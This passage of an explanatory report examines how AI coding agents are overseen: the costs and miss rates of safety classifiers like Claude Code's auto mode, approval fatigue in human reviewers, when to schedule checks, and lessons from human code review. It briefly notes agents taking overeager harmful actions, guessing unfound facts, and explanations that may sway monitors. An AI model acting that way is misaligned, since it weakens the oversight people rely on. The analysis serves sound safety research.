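Anthropic gives less detail about auto mode. At launch, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* said the mode might have a small effect on tokens, cost and latency. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging users on several plans for the extra tokens. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a page of notes on a personal site, reports that the charge has since ended on the API and other platforms too. The check still uses computing power, but users no longer have a financial reason to turn it off.

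Rereading the whole run at every check can use a lot of tokens. If each tool call adds 100 tokens to the record, a classifier would process about 2 million tokens over 200 checks, although the final record is only 20,000 tokens long. Caching greatly reduces the computation for most of these tokens by letting a model reuse work on text it has already processed. Auto mode's second stage, for example, can reuse almost all of the first stage's input.

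Waiting time varies even more. The times in the table are published times for one check, multiplied by the number of checks in a run with 200 checkable actions.

| Check | Time for one check | Time over the run |
|---|---|---|
| Noyan's intake classifier, using Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6–1.0 seconds | 0.6–1.0 seconds |
| Hossain and colleagues' check of recorded steps | 0.024 seconds | 5 seconds |
| She and colleagues' provenance guard | 3–7.5 seconds | 10–25 minutes |

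Noyan took the intake time from other people's benchmarks, and it covers only the wait for the first token of the answer. The provenance guard's 25 minutes would be hard to tolerate if a user were watching, but may not matter in an overnight job.

For plan checks, the only direct measurements here come from robots. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* compared how long agents took on harmless tasks with and without a guard. With the slowest guard, they took 20.4 times as long. With Llama Guard checking the text of the plan, they took 0.91 times as long. Llama Guard raised false alarms on 18.4% of harmless tasks when it checked the plan, and on 2.7% when it checked what the robot had perceived. The shorter time probably reflects these false alarms, because wrongly blocking a task ends it early. Speed comparisons should therefore count only the tasks that the agent finished.

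### Rates with different denominators

Published error rates often look comparable when they aren't. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's reviewer approves 99.1% of the actions it receives, and that 99.93% of all Codex's actions go ahead. The second figure includes actions inside the sandbox, which nobody reviewed.

Miss rates differ for a similar reason. In published results, auto mode missed 7% of synthetic attacks, 11% of dangerous commands inserted into testers' sessions, 17% of overeager actions from real work, and 70% of actions following vague requests. Anthropic also changed the classifier between some of these tests, so a lower miss rate could reflect a better classifier, an easier test or both.

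The rates also measure shares of different things. The 0.4% for auto mode is a share of harmless tool calls, Gusto's 10% is a share of sessions, and the 39% to 58% from Yan and colleagues is a share of alarms. Anthropic doesn't say whether its 10,000 tool calls included file reads and other actions that skip the classifier. If they did, the rate among the actions the classifier judged would be higher than 0.4%, and a false alarm in 200 such checks would be more likely than the 0.4% rate implies.

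The formula for the share of alarms that are real is reliable only if all its rates come from the same kind of work. The 17% calculated earlier only partly meets this condition, because the false positive rate was measured on ordinary traffic and the miss rate on a selected set. Applying error rates from a stress test to ordinary traffic creates a much worse mismatch. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, Ji and colleagues' error rates imply that only about 1 alarm in 1,000 would be real, but most ordinary actions are unlike the borderline cases in their benchmark.

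A company could avoid these problems by labelling a random sample of its own agents' actions. But if 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, it would have to label about 52,000 actions to find as many harmful ones as Anthropic used in March.

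## What people catch when asked to approve an agent's work

In the example of deleting production data, a ten-minute review by an engineer was worth adding only if the engineer caught at least half of the harmful deletions the classifier missed. In a controlled trial that Anthropic published in August 2026, people who approved commands in the middle of a coding session caught far fewer than that.

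### One dangerous command per tester

A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic compared these decisions with auto mode's verdicts on the same commands and published the totals.

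| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode caught 89%. The testers blocked only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so adding their review as a second check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. An engineer who spends ten minutes reviewing one deletion should do much better, but people don't spend that long on an ordinary approval prompt.

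Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, the tendency to approve without reading after many requests. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start. Even early in a session, testers missed about 83%, so fatigue can't explain most of the misses.

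The testers weren't protecting their own code, and they had a paid task to finish. Someone protecting an employer's database would probably read more carefully, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often developers catch harmful commands in their own projects. Anthropic was also testing its own product, although the vendor recorded the approvals. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode blocked during the trial, and an approver who rejected everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode's lead might also be smaller on vague requests like those Ji and colleagues used, where the harmful command looks much like a harmless one. Still, the gap was 75 percentage points, so a more realistic test would probably shrink it rather than reverse it.

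### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts whose holders had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded how much harm the agent did in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level the company tested.

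These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on why the system flags a session. Suppose each mode produces 126 seriously harmful sessions and the system flags them all. If it flags 2,000 sessions under manual approval, the harmful share is 6.3%. If it flags 5,250 under auto mode, perhaps because blocked commands look suspicious, the share is 2.4%, even though the number of harmful sessions is the same.

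Users also chose their own mode. Some may have kept manual approval because their work was risky, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Auto mode users may have given their agents longer tasks with more chances to do harm, which would have the opposite effect. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions or say whether it adjusted for such differences. The result fits the trial, but it is weak evidence that auto mode caused the lower rate.

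Some of the harm under manual approval may have come from commands that nobody reviewed, because users can write rules that let the agent run code without asking. By June 2026, about 48% of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that covered almost any code.

### Too many requests

People write such rules largely to stop the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about agents and files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without prompts, some of them to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

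*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 people about their habits. Thirteen admitted to clicking "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only 3 said they read them carefully. The paper's system limits each "Always Allow" to a specific boundary, whereas the ordinary version gives the agent unrestricted use of the tool. People can still click without reading, but doing so gives the agent less access.

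Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval can reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. A product that uses past approvals to learn what a user wants may therefore be relying on weak evidence.

The rarity of harmful requests may affect what people catch as much as the number of prompts does. Participants in the studies by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues stopped about 60% and 45% of bad requests, respectively, even with the simplest prompts. But more than a third of the requests in those studies were bad, so participants soon had a reason to keep reading them. Approving or denying requests was also their main job, while Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding done. The studies differ too much for a firm comparison, but removing routine prompts should help because people would see fewer requests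 and a larger share of them would matter.

### When to ask

A product that asks for approval less often has to choose when to ask. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people use agents for jobs such as booking travel and processing invoices. When a result was wrong, people usually checked the steps in the record from the start until they found the first error. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the work from that point. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one said that checking every step would be worse than doing the job alone.

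The researchers turned this pattern into a decision model. Every check takes time. If everything so far is right, the agent carries on. If something is wrong, the user also has to inspect the steps since the last check, and the agent has to redo the first wrong step and everything after it. When each step is right with probability *p*, the chance that all *k* steps since the last check are right is *p*ᵏ, and the chance that the first error is at step *m* is *p*ᵐ⁻¹(1 − *p*). The model multiplies the time each outcome takes by its probability and adds the results. An algorithm then works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule of checks with the lowest average time.

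The table applies a simplified version, with evenly spaced checks, to a 12-step task. It uses Zhou and colleagues' figures for image editing, in which each step takes 10 seconds and is right 91% of the time. The other times, 15 seconds for a check and 5 seconds to inspect each step when looking for an error, are invented.

| Check after every | Chance that those steps are all right | Average time for the task |
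|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 91% | 336 seconds |
| 2 steps | 83% | 254 seconds |
| 4 steps | 69% | 226 seconds |
| 6 steps | 57% | 227 seconds |
| 12 steps (only at the end) | 32% | 258 seconds |

Checking every step takes at least twelve checks to catch about one error. Checking only at the end saves most of the checking time, but by then two runs in three contain an error, and an early error can spoil everything after it. With a check every four steps, the user never has to search more than four steps for an error, and the agent never has to redo more than four at once. The best interval depends on the agent. If each step were right 99% of the time, checking only at the end would be quickest, at about 148 seconds compared with 158 if a halfway check were added.

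In the main experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task once with checks scheduled by the model and once with a check only at the end. The scheduled checks cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The scheduled checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Nobody in this experiment had to confirm every step, so the evidence that scheduled checks are better than constant confirmation comes only from the model.

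The experiment measured time, which is only part of what matters for safety. The model assumes people recognise an error when they check, but in 5 of the 40 trials in the first study, they failed to identify the error. It also assumes the agent can redo a bad step, which isn't true of a payment or an email. Zhou and colleagues suggest studying compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

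### Finding an error in the agent's record

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft Research studies of how well people find errors when they look for them. The studies used Magentic-UI, a web agent that records its steps in text and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

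In the first study, people gave the agent several jobs at once and could correct it as it worked. The result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list recipes and 10 of 12 attempts to compare the prices of aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and guessed it. Only three of the six people noticed the guess, and none of the three reached the right answer.

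The second study compared three summaries of a finished run. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so some of the difference may be due to the tasks. But people often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable, and a flowchart mainly shows the process.

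In the third study, which was a fairer test, each person judged four answers with the standard record and four with a new interface that linked the checklist to the record. Half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new interface, too small a change to mean much with 12 people. The paper's averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the whole gain came from people no longer rejecting correct answers.

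When people caught an error, the new interface did help them catch it faster (in 230 seconds on average, compared with 271). When they accepted a wrong answer, it also raised their average confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the checklist's green ticks contributed. A requirement got a tick whenever the agent recorded it as met, even if the agent was wrong.

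### Defects that pass the tests

Programmers have an advantage over people judging web research because they can run the agent's code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the supplied checks in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect: it passed the checks but broke one of the task's requirements. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

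Participants usually dealt with the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%).

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Made only a general check, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
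| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal the bug, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero. Most people did some extra checking, but many never tried a case that could expose the problem.

Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had fixed the defect. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into making the fix.

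People were more careful just after seeing the agent fail, but the effect may not last. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, people are likely to miss many silent defects in everyday work, where most results are correct.

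The success rate also rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen their earlier results. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but companies could try telling reviewers which defects they missed.

### Requests, evidence and the interface

Six tasks are too few to cause the fatigue that 50 prompts might. The programmers also had the code and the requirements in front of them, so most of their misses came from not knowing what to test or not understanding the result, which fewer requests wouldn't have fixed.

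Approval prompts also often leave out the evidence an approver needs. Most prompts in production show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script. Even a well-rested approver can't tell from that command what the script will do.

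Hossain and colleagues found with their four approval screens that better evidence helps people refuse harmful requests, but it takes effort to read. When people saw the full log instead of a short description, their correct answers to questions about what was happening rose from 57% to 77%, and their average score on a standard workload scale rose from 27 to 44. Putting that much detail into every prompt would probably worsen approval fatigue, so it makes sense only for the few requests that need a careful decision.

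Watching the agent work live gives people more evidence, but it also affects where they look. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues had 22 people use websites with manipulative designs, either alone or while watching recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent. People avoided the manipulation more often with the agent in 10 of 16 tasks, equally often in 4 and less often in 2. With a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data, for example, avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. Much of the improvement came from people stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they tended to look only at what the agent had chosen, and one said of the other products, "I did not even see other ones." Deliberate deception is even harder to notice. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues found that only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed that an attacker had compromised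 their agent.

The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's trial probably happened largely because people received too many requests, which also helps to explain why users switch prompts off. People approve opaque commands because they lack the evidence to judge them, and this is probably also why Hossain and colleagues' participants approved a good share of the harmful requests they saw with the shortest prompt. Better interfaces reduced those approvals and the time people needed to find errors, but they did not help people catch more of the web agent's wrong answers or more of the violations that depended on several earlier steps.

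Hossain and colleagues propose that software block the violations it can establish from its records and ask a person only when a fact is missing, with the missing fact identified in the prompt. They haven't tested this with people. It would reduce the number of requests, but the person would get the cases with the least evidence and would need a way to find the missing fact before deciding.

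## What human code review shows about timing and size

Programmers review each other's work at stages that roughly match those of an agent's run, and researchers have studied some of these reviews for fifty years.

In a requirements review, a team checks what the customer wants before designing anything, which resembles judging a task at intake. In a design inspection, colleagues check the detailed design before anyone writes the code, which resembles reviewing an agent's plan. Code review usually happens before the author merges a change into the shared codebase, so it can stop the change from taking effect, like a check on an action, although one change may contain a whole day's work. After release, the team can only repair the faults that users and monitoring reveal.

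### Inspecting a design before anyone writes the code

Much of the early evidence comes from IBM. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a formal meeting of about four people: a moderator, the designer, the programmer who will write the code, and a tester. Each of them first studies the design alone. In the meeting, one of them (usually the programmer) explains how the code will work, covering every branch of the logic, while the others look for errors. They don't discuss solutions. The designer fixes the errors afterwards, and the moderator makes sure that none remains. If the fixes change more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again. The team inspects the code in the same way once it is written.

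Fagan measured how much time inspections saved on part of a large operating system, which 3 programmers designed and 13 coded. For every thousand lines of code, inspecting the design saved a net 94 programmer-hours and inspecting the code saved 51. A third inspection, after unit testing, took 20 hours more than it saved. At the insurer Aetna, inspections of a 4,439-line program found 82% of the errors ever found in it. Unit tests found the rest, and no more appeared in acceptance testing or in six months of use.

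These results favour early review, but Fagan worked for IBM, which published the paper in its own journal. He also warned that the results wouldn't hold in every situation. The designs were far more detailed than most agents' plans. Each statement would become three to ten instructions of code, so the inspectors could follow the logic closely. A plan like "find old branches, then remove them" doesn't have enough detail for that. Inspection was also slow. By Fagan's figures, inspecting a thousand lines of systems code took 90 to 100 person-hours, including the fixes.

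### The disputed cost of late defects

Fagan also wrote that fixing an error early costs 10 to 100 times less than fixing it in the second half of a project. Many engineers treat a multiplier like this as a law of software, and if it held for agents, it would be a strong argument for reviewing plans. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced citations for the claim and found that nearly all led back to a 1981 textbook by the software engineer Barry Boehm or to his related work. Fagan's paper was one of the textbook's four original sources. A later paper listed nine sources for the effect, but by Menzies and colleagues' count, only one used real project data and four were invented examples.

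They then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. For each defect, developers had logged the stages at which it arose and was removed, and the time they spent on it. The table shows the median time per defect in minutes.

| Where the defect arose | Removed in the first review of that stage | Removed in unit testing | Removed in integration testing | Removed in system testing |
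|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

No fix time in the study rose a hundredfold. Only one increase was statistically significant. Defects from the planning stage took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 in unit testing. That doesn't prove that delay is harmless, because times varied so much that the tests could not distinguish a rise from 13 to 33 minutes from chance. The slowest tenth of requirements defects took more than 42 minutes each in the first review and more than 126 in system testing.

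All 171 teams used a development method from the employer of two of the researchers. The method involves a lot of early review, which may have removed the defects that would have cost the most to fix later. The projects were also mostly small, with a median length of about two months. The biggest limitation is that the data stop at delivery. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM have reported that, in large projects, defects found after delivery cost 137 and 117 times as much to fix as early ones, although nobody can check the data behind those ratios.

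The argument for early review therefore can't rest on a fixed multiplier. A mistake probably becomes much harder to fix once other people start to depend on it, which in software mostly happens at release. For an agent, a bad edit in a private copy of the code is like a defect found before release, and a mistaken email is like a defect found after release. Catching a mistake in the plan matters much more when it stops the agent from sending that email than when it only saves the agent from redoing ten minutes of private work.

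### How much a reviewer can read

The usual advice on the size of a code change comes largely from a company that sells review software. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises Smart Bear's study of a team at Cisco that used its product. In the ten months ending in May 2006, 50 developers reviewed every change to a conferencing system before it entered the codebase. The study covered 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines of code.

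Reviewers found far fewer defects per line once a change exceeded 200 lines. Smart Bear recommends reviewing about 200 lines at a time and never more than 400, reading no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. It suspects that anyone who reads more than 1,000 lines an hour isn't really looking at the code.

Conley, in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, found some weaknesses in the full report. Smart Bear took its defect counts from a random sample of 300 reviews, and reviewers found no defects in 61% of them. The study had no control group. Reviewers also found defects at a fairly steady rate, around 15 an hour, whatever the size of the change.

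That steady rate weakens the case for a sharp limit at 200 lines. A reviewer who finds 15 defects in an hour has found 75 per thousand lines in a 200-line change but only 15 per thousand in a 1,000-line one, without being any less attentive. Large changes may also contain more routine code with fewer defects to find, and the study couldn't measure how many the reviewers missed. It is safer to conclude that reviewers need time in proportion to the material and that their attention fades after an hour or so. Fagan noticed the same thing at IBM, where he limited inspection sessions to two hours.

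In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author had added notes to guide the reviewer through the change. Reviewers found almost no defects in these changes. Smart Bear read a sample and concluded that the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes. Conley suspects that the notes made reviewers less critical, and he points out that the report doesn't show how often they found defects in the lines with notes.

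If he is right, an agent's explanations could sway the people who approve its actions, as Anthropic worried they would sway auto mode's classifier. Approvers might benefit from reading the command before the explanation.

### What reviewers at Microsoft and Google find

Reviewers also seem to find fewer defects than their colleagues expect. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird observed 17 Microsoft developers at work, classified 570 review comments, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Of the programmers, 44% gave finding defects as their main reason for code review. But only 14% of the comments were about defects, mostly small logic errors. Another 29% suggested improvements, such as making the code more readable. Only five of the 570 comments were about security.

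Mäntylä and Lassenius found a similar balance in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, which examined 9 industrial and 23 student reviews. They counted anything that made code harder to understand or change as a defect. By that definition, 75% of the defects reviewers found did not affect the software's visible behavior.

These counts don't show how many defects the reviewers missed, and many changes may have had none. But the Microsoft interviews suggest that reviewers kept to small points partly because they often didn't understand the change well enough to say more. In the survey, 91% of programmers said that unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, mainly in that it went deeper. A person who approves an agent's work in an unfamiliar system is likely to have the same problem.

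Google keeps code reviews small. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, analysed records of 9 million changes there, interviewed 12 developers and surveyed 44. The median change affected 24 lines and had one reviewer, and the median review was over in less than four hours. The median developer reviewed four changes a week and spent 2.6 hours a week reviewing.

All 44 respondents called code review at Google valuable, but only two said that the comments on their latest change had pointed out a bug. That rate could easily justify the time if the bugs were serious, and Google had introduced code review mainly to make programmers write code that others could understand. Both studies had authors who worked for the company they studied, but these findings aren't especially flattering to either company.

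### Telling reviewers what to look for

Reviewers overlook even easily recognised security flaws. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which developers often missed a common and easily detected vulnerability. When the researchers told them that the change contained a vulnerability, many of those who had missed it found it.

Braz and Aeberhard (2022), in *Less is More*, tested a milder hint in an online experiment with 150 participants, most of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Asking them to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when the researchers tailored it to the flaws in the code change under review.

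Taken literally, the eightfold increase means that reviewers without the instruction caught at most one vulnerability in eight, though they may have caught more if the figure refers to odds. Lack of skill alone can't explain the low rate, since a single instruction improved it so much. Those reviewers probably weren't thinking about security at all.

Based on this finding, an approval prompt for an agent could name the particular risk, such as "this deletes files that other people use". But participants in the experiment received their instruction for only one review, so the effect might not last over many prompts.

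### Reviewing code that an agent wrote

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in 2025 found agents' code harder to understand because they hadn't written it themselves. One spent "quite a bit of time understanding the code" to change something as small as a font size. Another compared reading the code to reading someone else's handwriting. Agents also produce so much code that even simple problems are hard to trace.

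Developers reviewed agents' code more closely when the stakes were higher. One reviewed an agent's additions to an established codebase more strictly than a colleague's work, and another read and approved every line when the code was part of a larger system. But developers let agents work almost freely on prototypes. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems, because models often make the same mistakes.

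Interviews can't show how many faults these habits let through. The closest measurement comes from an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which people fixed only 39% of the silent defects in an agent's code. Those programs were short, so the volume of code alone can't explain the low figure.

OpenAI has a model review the code as well. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that reads a proposed change, explores the rest of the codebase and runs code to check suspected problems. By October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company.

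OpenAI deliberately let the reviewer miss some faults in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. The company wants comments that maximise this sum:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a developer needs 5 minutes to check a comment, a false alarm wastes another 10, and a correct comment saves an hour. The comment is then worth making if it has more than about a 21% chance of being correct. But if a correct warning would save 10,000 minutes, or about a month of recovery work, it is worth making even if it is right only about once in 670 times. OpenAI's preference for precision therefore suits ordinary code better than irreversible actions, because tests and later reviews offer more chances to catch a fault in ordinary code.

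OpenAI already makes a similar distinction between deployment and training. It lets an automated check be oversensitive when the check grades code during a model's training, because nobody has to read the false alarms.

Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the deployed reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that Codex had written alone, and 46% of those comments led to an edit, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. OpenAI takes the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer still works on code written by its own underlying model. However, when the company gave the reviewer less compute, its detection of known faults fell faster on Codex's code than on human code.

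The 52.7% is only a rough measure of precision. An author may accept a doubtful suggestion because Codex can make the edit in seconds, or ignore a correct one because the fault doesn't matter. The figure also doesn't show how many faults the reviewer missed. OpenAI, which was assessing its own product, tested that only on faults people had already identified. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may come to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

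### Which lessons apply to agents

A proposed code change is complete and doesn't take effect until someone merges it. The reviewer can run it, ask a colleague or come back to it tomorrow, and the team can usually reverse it after merging. An agent's plan, by contrast, is often incomplete, and an action may take effect as soon as someone approves it.

Fagan's results on early review apply best to detailed plans that the agent will follow. His rule about inspecting material again after substantial changes is also useful, but a 5% threshold would be a poor guide for agents. Changing one recipient in a long plan alters much less than 5% of the text but could send the accounts to the wrong person.

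The advice to keep changes small applies fairly directly to plans. At Smart Bear's recommended speed, one of the 213-line plans from Foerster and colleagues' system would take about half an hour to review. A single action, though, can be too small to review alone. A shell command may make sense only alongside the commands before it, whereas a 24-line change at Google is usually a complete piece of work that a reviewer can understand by itself. A better unit for human review is probably one finished piece of work, such as a reorganised folder, staged in a separate copy as in *Cordon*.

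Of the findings from human code review, the limits on reviewers' workload apply most clearly to reviewing agents. Google's median developer reviewed four changes a week, while some of Anthropic's testers answered more than 50 prompts in one session. These workloads are very different, even though a prompt takes much less reading than a code change.

Google's reviews can also take hours because the author can do other work while waiting. A Codex run of 200 actions needs about 14 reviews at the rate in OpenAI's snapshot. If each took four hours, the agent would spend more than two days waiting. People can therefore review an agent's work carefully at a few points in a run, but most checks on individual actions have to be automatic.

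Code review also teaches authors to make fewer mistakes, but agents don't automatically get this benefit. Fagan's programmers learned which errors they tended to make and improved during the same project. At Google, developers in their first year receive more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues, partly because reviewers have more to explain to them. An agent that starts each session afresh will repeat a mistake unless someone records the lesson. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study recorded such lessons by constantly revising the instruction file that the team's agent reads before starting work.
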